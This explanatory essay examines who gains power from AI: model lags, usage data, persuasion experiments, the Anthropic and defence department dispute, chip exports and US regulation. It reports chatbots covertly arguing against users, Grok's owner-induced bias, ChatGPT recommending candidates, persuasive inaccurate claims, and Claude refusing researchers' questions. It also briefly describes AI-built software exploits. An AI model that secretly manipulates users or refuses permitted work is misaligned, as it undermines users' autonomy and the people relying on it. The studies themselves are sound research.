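The highest-scoring open-weight models in Epoch's data for early 2026 come from Chinese companies, mainly Moonshot and Z.ai. American companies also publish weights, but usually not those of their best models. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it released GPT-5, whose weights it kept private. gpt-oss-120b scores 9 points lower than GPT-5.

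Companies that publish their models' weights can stop doing so. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in 2023 but sells access to Muse Spark, its April 2026 model. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models but offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API. Volunteers and small firms that build on open-weight models therefore depend on a few companies' business plans and on the Chinese government, which could forbid publication.

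They also need somewhere to find the models. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka rüzgarı sürüyor* (2026) reports that Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the best-known site for downloading them. Nvidia has a good reason to keep the site open, because everyone who runs a model needs chips. But the dominant chip supplier would then set the site's rules. Narechania and Sitaraman warned in 2024 that dominant platforms had previously used open-source software to entrench themselves, and that open models would not reduce concentration in chips and cloud computing.

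### What a person can run at home

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, as by far the largest open-weight model. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even if each took only half a byte, the weights would fill 1,400 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Google's Gemma 4 31B has 31 billion parameters and would need about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card.

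Someone who wants to run Kimi K3 will usually have to rent machines, and so depends on a cloud company, but can move the same weights to another provider. People who own their hardware are more independent but have to use a weaker model. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from no more than a year earlier. Someone using such a card could be up to 14 points behind the frontier, about twice as far as someone who can run the best open-weight model.

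### Why the same lag can matter more

If progress speeds up, a constant lag in months becomes a larger gap in ability. At 14 points a year, a six-month lag is a gap of 7 points, but if the rate doubles, it is a gap of 14. Even at a steady rate, the gap can matter more as models improve, because a more capable model can do more in six months. In 2023 a six-month lead meant better essays and fewer mistakes, but a company with six months' exclusive use of a model that does much of its research could use the time to extend its lead.

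The lag between frontier and open-weight models matters less once open-weight models are good enough for a task. In computer security, the lag protects defenders if it is longer than the time they need to repair their software, for example if they get a new model six months before attackers do and need three months for repairs. It gives no protection once the attackers' model is good enough. Epoch reported in October 2026 that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could read security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turn them into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Attackers could do the same without a frontier model if they acted before users received the update.

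### What money buys

All these lags are measured from models that developers have released or disclosed. Epoch notes that leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, its staff are nine months ahead of the best open-weight model instead of six, a lead of more than 10 points. Outsiders cannot measure this lead until the company releases or discloses the model.

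The most expensive version of a model is often only slightly better on tests. GPT-5.5 Pro scores about 1 point more than GPT-5.5, which is less than the margin of error and equal to about a month of progress. The gap is much larger for cheaper versions. GPT-5.4 mini scores 7 points less than GPT-5.4, equal to about six months of progress, and the even smaller GPT-5.4 nano scores 10 points less. Someone whose plan includes only a small model can be as far behind as someone who relies on open-weight models.

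Karpathy worried about a time when money could buy a much better model, and money can now also buy much more work from the same model. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that one researcher and its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had examined the scheme for two years without finding the attack. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of usage. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

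Few people could spend $100,000 on an attempt that might fail, but a university department or a criminal gang could, and an intelligence agency could pay for hundreds. If costs fell thirtyfold, as they did between o1 and DeepSeek-R1, the same attempt would cost about $3,300. An attempt also required access to the model, which Anthropic controlled.

### From market shares to control

A high market share gives a company power only over those who cannot go elsewhere, and most companies at the frontier cannot do without one another. Google is the closest to independent, because it designs chips, rents out machines, trains models and has an application with a billion users, but it still needs others to manufacture its chips. Several companies could delay a frontier developer by refusing to supply it, but none could build a frontier model alone. Power over AI is therefore concentrated in a small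 group whose members can obstruct one another, which is safer than a monopoly as long as they do not act together.

The same figures are very weak evidence about who gains power over other people, because they don't separate tenants from landlords or protesters from police forces.

Wealth figures come closer to measuring control over society, because money buys lobbyists, newspapers and companies. Using Federal Reserve data, Herbst reports that the richest 1 percent of American households held 32.5 percent of the country's wealth in mid-2026, up from 30.9 percent at the end of 2024. The bottom half's share fell from 2.4 to 2.3 percent. Rising AI stock prices probably contributed, but the richest 1 percent held 22.8 percent in 1989, so most of the increase since then came before AI companies were worth much.

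## Usage records and experiments: what individuals gain and how far AI moves opinion

Records of what people use chatbots for, and experiments on their work and opinions, help show whether chatbots let people do more than before and whether the companies behind them can change what people think. The number of users, even if it is a billion, doesn't show either. The same evidence can be used to check Karpathy's claim that ordinary people benefited from language models before companies and governments did.

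### Who uses chatbots, and for what

The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent in June 2024 to 73 percent a year later, according to Gizmodo's summary of OpenAI's research. OpenAI (2026) reported that the balance between work and other use followed past trends in early 2026. People are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT produce something, such as code or an edited text, at work as outside work, where they mostly ask questions.

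These figures fit Karpathy's claim, but they probably understate business use because they cover only accounts that individuals manage, not company accounts or the programming tool Codex (OpenAI, *Signals individual data*, 2026). Some of the rise from 53 to 73 percent may have come from employers buying company accounts for their staff, which removes work messages from the data and raises the personal share of the rest. Anthropic (2026) classed a smaller share of conversations with its model Claude as personal, about 35 percent on weekdays and just under half at weekends in June.

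Official surveys avoid this problem by asking people directly. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that about 33 percent of EU residents aged 16 to 74 used generative AI in 2025. More people used it privately (about 25 percent) than for work (15 percent). Among companies with at least ten employees, 20 percent used some form of AI, up from 13.5 percent in 2024.

A count of users doesn't distinguish someone who asks for a recipe from someone whose AI agents work all night. Anthropic also measured the tokens that each conversation used. Work conversations about the tasks of the best-paid third of occupations typically used about twice as many tokens as those about the tasks of the worst-paid third. The relationship between pay and token use is loose. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only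 about a twentieth as many tokens.

Differences between countries are much larger. Anthropic divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means use is proportional to population. In September 2025, Anthropic gave Singapore a score of 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. By June 2026, Singapore had reached 5.81, according to El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude*. Australia led with 6.40, while Brazil had 0.96 and Haiti 0.14. The average working-age Australian therefore used Claude about 46 times as much as the average working-age Haitian.

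OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) is more encouraging, describing countries in Latin America, Africa and Oceania as catching up in ChatGPT use per person. Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose furthest in the rankings in the second quarter of 2026. But a country can rise by passing those just above it even while the gap between it and the leaders grows. Claude also attracts an unusual number of programmers, so its usage records may exaggerate the advantage of rich countries.

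### How far organisations have caught up

Anthropic is the most extreme case of an organisation catching up. In April 2026 the monthly value of its staff's Claude use, at the prices customers pay, overtook the company's monthly spending on employees, excluding pay in shares. By September that use was worth more than 250 times its January value, according to Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Anthropic doesn't pay those prices, and few companies know the technology as well. Still, Karpathy's argument that large organisations change slowly does not apply to all of them.

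Supervision limits how much work companies can give AI. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that AI agents at Anthropic spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person to answer a question or approve a step. Someone working alone soon runs out of attention, but a company can hire more people to direct agents.

Governments are harder to judge from these records, because a ministry with its own contract does not appear in OpenAI's data on individuals. They were not behind in every kind of AI, since Chinese police were buying facial recognition years before the public had chatbots. Karpathy's claim therefore applies only to chatbots, and it no longer describes who uses them most intensively.

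### Who gains skill

The best-known study of AI and skill is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They followed 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies, which the agents could ignore. The company introduced the assistant gradually, so the economists could compare agents who had it with those who didn't have it yet.

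Agents with the assistant solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced gained about 30 percent, while the best agents gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. The assistant was trained on past conversations, so it probably passed on the best agents' habits to everyone else.

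A field experiment in Kenya had nearly the opposite result. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave randomly chosen small-business owners an AI adviser they could consult on WhatsApp (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*). On average, the adviser made no clear difference. Businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15 percent, while those that had been doing badly did about 8 percent worse. The struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems.

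One likely explanation is that the assistant can do more of a support agent's job than a shopkeeper's. A support agent's question usually has a known answer, which the assistant can supply. A shopkeeper has to decide what to ask, judge which suggestions would work in her street, and find the money to try them. AI helps weaker performers most when it does the part they are bad at, but stronger performers may gain more when success still depends on the user's judgement.

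The AI in both studies was much weaker than today's. A current model might give shopkeepers better advice, which would help the weaker businesses. It might also handle support agents' whole conversations, in which case improving the agents' skills would matter much less.

### Why a smaller skill gap need not give workers power

Suppose an experienced agent solves 30 problems a day and a novice solves 20, and AI raises these figures to 31 and 27. If the company replaces the experienced agent with a novice, it now loses four solved problems a day instead of ten, so threatening to leave gives her less bargaining power. The novice solves seven more problems a day but is also easier to replace, because AI would help anyone hired in her place just as much.

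Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café model describes this codification. The best agents are in the position of the café managers, because their knowledge has moved into a system that the company controls. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond ask whether workers should be paid for the data they supply to such systems.

Workers gain bargaining power if they can take their new abilities elsewhere. A novice who rents a general-purpose model keeps it when she changes jobs, and might use it to start her own business, but she loses an assistant that depends on her employer's records. The studies measured what people produced, so they don't show how well those people could have done after leaving.

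Business Today reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hiring fell from 27 to 9 percent. The share could have fallen only because the company hired many more senior people, and one AI company is a poor guide to the labour market. But if other employers did the same, beginners, whom AI helps most at work, would have fewer chances to be hired. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, early-career workers were the most worried about losing their jobs. The users who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic, though people who expect to lose from AI may be less likely to use it heavily.

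Full automation would weaken workers further. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026) describes a model in which every fully automated task shifts its whole wage bill from workers to owners of capital. In the middle scenario, wages fall from 60 to 56.1 percent of national income by 2030. In the extreme scenario, they fall to 45.2 percent, while output is 32.4 percent higher than it would be without AI. Compared with the same baseline, pay is 11.5 percent lower for office and professional work but 33.6 percent higher for other work. These are scenarios, not forecasts, but they suggest that workers such as plumbers could gain bargaining power while accountants lose it.

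### AI against skilled persuaders

Hadshar's worry about a handful of people shaping what everyone else believes depends on whether AI can change minds. In a written conversation, it can do so better than expert humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people in Britain. In the first three, participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. The table compares the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted about something non-political.

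| Human persuaders | Change they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same kind of debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place.

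AI's main advantage seems to be the amount of information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

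In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to a professional canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to AI raised it by 21.3 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on political behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on opinions and on behaviour can be uncorrelated.

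### How long the effect lasts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

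A 1.9-point effect most of a year after one short chat is still surprising. It also suggests that anyone who wanted lasting influence would have to keep talking to people, and nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

### Whether anyone is listening

The participants in these experiments were paid to read an argument. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is the easy part for AI, while getting people's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. For example, one American campaign firm sent more than 3 million texts but had about 35,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 86 messages, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

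Getting people's attention is also part of the cost of persuading them. Felix Simon cites an estimate that includes this expense and puts the cost per persuaded voter at $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional methods. A campaign with $1 million could therefore persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 people with AI instead of 10,000. That would matter in a close race but wouldn't transform campaigns, and a campaign with ten times the money would still have a large advantage.

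The owner of a popular chatbot already has people's attention, so the most relevant experiment is the one in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

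Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. An experiment of this size can hardly distinguish that effect from zero. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into political arguments.

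The small covert effect could mean that people resisted the hidden arguments or that they rarely encountered them, since few people discuss economic policy with a chatbot every week. If the subject rarely came up, a chatbot's owner might have more influence over things people often ask about, such as which product to buy. But even a real effect of 1 percentage point among 100 million users would change a million people's answers about the policy, though not necessarily their votes.

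Outside experiments, there is little sign that AI has persuaded people on a large scale. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in studies, its effects should be visible by now. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that sponsors spent at least $187 million on AI-made advertisements in the 2026 American midterms. More than 90 percent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. But the advertisements were not interactive, and CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* notes that Republicans faced wider discontent among voters. We can't tell whether the advertisements helped, because we don't know how Republicans would have done without them.

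Experiments lasting minutes or weeks can measure how much a conversation changes opinions and how quickly the change fades, but not what happens when people rely on the same model for ten years, or when newspapers discover a hidden bias and users leave. Control over society also requires more than changed survey answers, because the new opinions would have to affect an election, a law or a purchase, and keep doing so after opponents had noticed and responded.

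### What the owner of a chatbot can change

A model's owner can change what millions of people read without retraining the model. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute (OII) recreated a feature on the social network X that uses the model Grok to explain posts. OII's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* reports that Grok treated posts against abortion more favourably than posts supporting abortion rights. The researchers removed X's instructions one at a time and traced the imbalance to one instruction to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary". They also simulated how small biases spread through a network and gradually shift opinion. The simulation is weaker evidence than the test of Grok because it depends on assumptions about how readers react.

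ChatGPT's answers about voting also changed abruptly. Princeton researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT through the accounts of 160 users before the 2026 midterms and 167 a week afterwards, changing only the tense (*After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for*, CITP Blog, 2026). Before the vote, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Afterwards it did so in 34 of 616, mostly favouring Democrats. It had also stopped citing the non-partisan voting information that OpenAI had added for the election.

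The Princeton researchers could not tell whether the end of the election or the past tense caused the change. Explicit recommendations were still rare, and by then nobody could act on them. But the change did not depend on what ChatGPT remembered about each user, which suggests a general rule caused it. A company that can make such a rule could also make a different one for the week before a vote.

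Chatbots may influence consumer choices more easily than political views, because people often ask them what to buy. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had participants choose between two imaginary index funds, one plainly better. A chatbot that recommended the better fund increased the share who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that recommended the worse fund reduced that share by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

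Warnings can weaken a chatbot's influence in political conversations. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their party, which cut its influence on their mistaken economic beliefs by 28 percent. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade also weakens its influence, while Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not. But politicians could use accusations of bias to make supporters distrust accurate answers, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants partly did.

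### Whether rival persuaders cancel out

Opposing campaigns cancel out only if they reach similar people with similar force. Suppose each conversation moves a voter 10 points, and one party talks to 30 percent of voters while the other talks to 20 percent. The first party makes a net gain of 1 point on average across the electorate. If both parties talk to 20 percent of voters, but one party's model moves people 12 points and the other's moves them 9, the party with the more persuasive model makes a net gain of 0.6 points.

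*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in experiments with 19,145 participants and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations could make people less confident in their views, for up to 21 days, but not more confident. If that holds generally, even evenly matched chatbots arguing opposite sides could leave voters less sure of their views, which would help whoever benefits when the public is confused or apathetic.

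Cheap AI persuasion tools can still help weak challengers. CBS News describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in strongly Republican West Virginia, whose campaign used AI chatbots to text voters. Chatbots let a campaign talk with far more people than its staff and volunteers could reach in person. A small charity could use the same tools against a richer rival. For these groups, making their case at all may matter more than having the most persuasive model.

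Competition between campaigns does not correct a hidden bias in a chatbot that both sides' voters use, because neither side knows the bias exists. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that a supplier could decide which positions its model will argue for. Two parties could then pay the same price for the same model and still get unequal help. A party refused by one supplier could go to another that sold an equally persuasive model. If there were no such supplier, the party would have to rely on human canvassers or a weaker model.

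## Recent contests between companies, governments and independents

In 2026 Anthropic, an AI supplier, refused terms set by one of its customers, the US defence department. Their dispute is one of several recent contests in which companies, governments and independents tried to overrule one another. The others concern exports of AI chips, American laws on AI, and what people managed to change without a company's money or a government's authority. Contests that make the news over-represent open conflict, because most AI contracts between companies and governments attract little attention, and journalists have nothing to report when a company gives in quietly. These cases are therefore better evidence of what each form of power can do than of how often anyone uses it.

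### Anthropic and the defence department

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year defence agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the terms. The military could use Claude for purposes such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets on their own. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract, because it could not see what the military typed, or alter or switch off a model the military had already installed.

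In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but thought current models were too unreliable to power them.

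The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, did not want any supplier to have a veto over military decisions. On 9 January 2026 he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract. Both he and suppliers that wanted limits on use could appeal to democracy. Limits in a contract can protect citizens from uses that legislators have not yet thought to ban, but citizens cannot vote out a company's directors.

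On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to label it a supply chain risk if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. He refused on 26 February, and the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

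| Date in 2026 | Measure | Effect | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump's directive | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products | A California court found it unlawful retaliation |
| 27 February | Hegseth's directive | Banned military contractors from all business with Anthropic, even unrelated business | The same court found that no law authorised it |
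| 3 March | Designation under a 2010 procurement law | Excluded Anthropic from purchases for national security systems | The same court found it unlawful |
| 3 March | Exclusion under a 2018 supply-chain law | Removed Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain | An appeals court in Washington upheld it |

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them and had given it no chance to respond first. The 2010 law concerns sabotage by an adversary, but the officials' conduct suggested they did not fear sabotage. On 4 March, a day after the designation, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

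The appeals court reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, because it applied the other law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the majority read the 2018 law as requiring only a reasonable judgement that a product is risky, whatever its maker intends. The dissenting judge thought this law required malice too. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary.

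The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. Both look less serious in the California court's record. The refusals came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. Amodei had also told the department before the ban that Anthropic did not object to its tools being used in the operation.

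Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government had to win only once, because a contractor that uses Claude in its work for the department still faces legal trouble whatever the California court decided. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

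### Why the military could replace Claude

Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and on 27 February, the day his deadline expired, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the contract, which allows use for "all lawful purposes". The contract bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so on its own this clause adds little to the existing rules.

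OpenAI added stronger terms on 2 March, after public criticism. The new terms prohibit deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data, the gap Amodei had described. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a separate agreement. The Intercept (2026) was unconvinced and wrote that OpenAI's muddled messages had raised more questions about its willingness to do what the government wanted.

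OpenAI also kept more practical control than Anthropic had. Its models run only in the cloud, behind filters that OpenAI operates and can update, and security-cleared OpenAI staff are involved. A department mainly worried about a supplier interfering would be unlikely to choose this arrangement, though it may have trusted OpenAI more. The dispute seems to have been at least as much about who could openly set limits on the military as about what those limits were.

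Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers' models by 10 September. Michael said that depending on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading company can change from month to month. Neither side gave way on the two disputed uses. The department lost access to Claude, while Anthropic's total revenue kept growing even though it lost the department as a customer.

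Anthropic had more leverage with a product that nobody else could supply. In April it began offering its new model, Mythos, to selected organisations for defending computer systems. The California court cites news reports that the NSA and NASA had started using it within weeks, less than two months after Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic could have hurt the company much more than losing the military as a customer. Anthropic estimated that if the government's measures were restored, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars in 2026. The courts have so far blocked that broader ban, but they never questioned the department's right to buy from someone else. The legal publication Lawfare had argued in June that the government did not need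 extraordinary powers to stop buying from Anthropic, because it could end contracts and decline renewals.

### Chip exports and China's response

The American government has also restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, to slow Chinese AI, especially military AI. To keep selling there, Nvidia designed chips that fell just below the legal limits, so the government tightened the limits a year later, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

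Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that restrictions would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. The government partly accepted this argument. The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip* reports that the White House blocked the B30A, a weakened version of Nvidia's newest design, in November 2025. A month later Trump allowed exports of the older H200, with the government taking 25 percent of each sale. Officials saw this as a compromise between selling China the best chips and selling it none, according to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). The H200 was still almost six times as powerful as the best chip Nvidia could previously sell there. By May 2026 the government had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD to Chinese companies.

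The Chinese government was ambivalent about Nvidia's H200 chips. It wanted computing power now and independence from American suppliers later, and importing chips helped with the first but hindered the second. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many H200s they needed, and considered making them buy Chinese chips as well. By January officials had told some companies that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). For a time, the American government was restricting sales of the H200 to slow China down, while the Chinese government was restricting them to make China self-sufficient.

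Chinese companies also got computing power by renting Nvidia chips in other countries, especially Malaysia. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate that this supplied 24 percent of China's AI compute. Renting was legal because in May 2025 the Trump administration had shelved a Biden-era rule that would have restricted chip exports worldwide. On 19 November 2026 the US government issued a rule giving companies abroad that rent large amounts of Nvidia computing power to Chinese firms 90 days to get an American licence or drop those customers. Companies that do neither risk fines, criminal charges or a place on a trade blacklist.

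*Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026) puts the threshold at only about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. It also reports a forecast that all of China will have the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using about that much a year earlier. The two figures come from different methods, but they suggest that the export controls are limiting China's computing power, even though Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models.

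The government cannot inspect every data centre, so it depends on Nvidia. On 30 November Nvidia said it would apply the new rule worldwide and require foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips to use software that checks where the chips are. Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026) calls this a change for Huang, who had lobbied against strict controls for years. The announcement came a few weeks after he briefly lost his job in a scandal that revived doubts about whether Nvidia's best chips were reaching China. According to Mint, Trump helped reinstate him.

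Smugglers still evade enforcement. On 3 December Huang told a Senate committee that they were moving computers with Nvidia chips and that no single company could stop them. Nvidia's software covers a little over 100,000 processors, far fewer than the government has approved for shipment to China alone.

Nvidia won a partial victory on sales and then gave way on enforcement, while the US government changed its mind at least twice about what could be sold. The export controls also give China a reason to depend less on Nvidia. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* reports that several Chinese laboratories now take a year or more between releases instead of six months, but also that Huawei expects to finish its next AI chip three quarters early. The Chinese government drew the same lesson from depending on Nvidia as the Pentagon did from depending on Anthropic. Each time a supplier or its government uses a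 customer's dependence as leverage, customers have more reason to find a substitute.

### The fight over American rules

Companies can also try to shape the law before it applies to them. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed him. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposed legislation for the companies that build frontier models. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

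A useful test of that charge is to ask whom each proposal would burden.

| Amodei's proposal | Effect on a leading company | Effect on companies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory risk assessments and outside testing | Small cost relative to its revenue | Larger relative cost, for those the law covers |
| Evaluators inside companies | Little change for Anthropic, which already has some | A new cost and a risk to trade secrets |
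| Government power to block risky training | Likely to affect it first | Likely to affect them later, if at all |
| A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Lost time at the frontier | A chance to catch up, unless they have to wait too |

The first two proposals fit Sacks's charge better than the last two. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take about 0.03 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20 percent for a company with sales of $100 million. A 90-day wait would hurt the leader more. At the recent rate of progress on Epoch AI's index, a complete halt of 90 days would mean losing about 3.5 points, roughly half the measured lead over open-weight models. The actual loss would be smaller, since other research could continue. A company that wanted only to keep rivals out would be unlikely to propose such a wait,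 unless it expected the rule to bind its rivals as well or never to pass.

An earlier document gives Sacks more support. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it was weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

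Amodei's public November plan seems to give the government more power to intervene than the private October draft did. Anthropic may have moved in response to the criticism, or it may be easier to be bold in an essay than in a bill that has to pass. The leak mattered either way, because it let people who were not involved in the drafting object while the text could still change.

The White House could act on AI without Congress. An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary testing of AI models, run by the NSA, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. A task force can coordinate agencies, but it cannot create the legal duties Amodei asked for. Trump told Reuters in early November that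 he didn't mind guardrails, but two weeks later Bloomberg quoted him as opposing any form of robust regulation.

States have acted without waiting for the federal government. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over how it tests its models, and OpenAI called the suit unfair. A company with little to fear from a reluctant president and a friendly Congress can still lose in California, which is why companies care so much whether a federal law would override the states.

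Companies and their investors also spent on the midterm elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group funded by AI investors and executives, had raised about $125 million by the end of 2025 and opposed candidates who favoured strict state rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, in February 2026. After the vote, the publication Transformer judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups had done well, but that AI seemed to decide few contests outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won both houses by wide margins for many reasons, so the result shows at most that a large budget was not enough. Because Anthropic helped fund the side that did better, the result also does not show that voters beat the companies.

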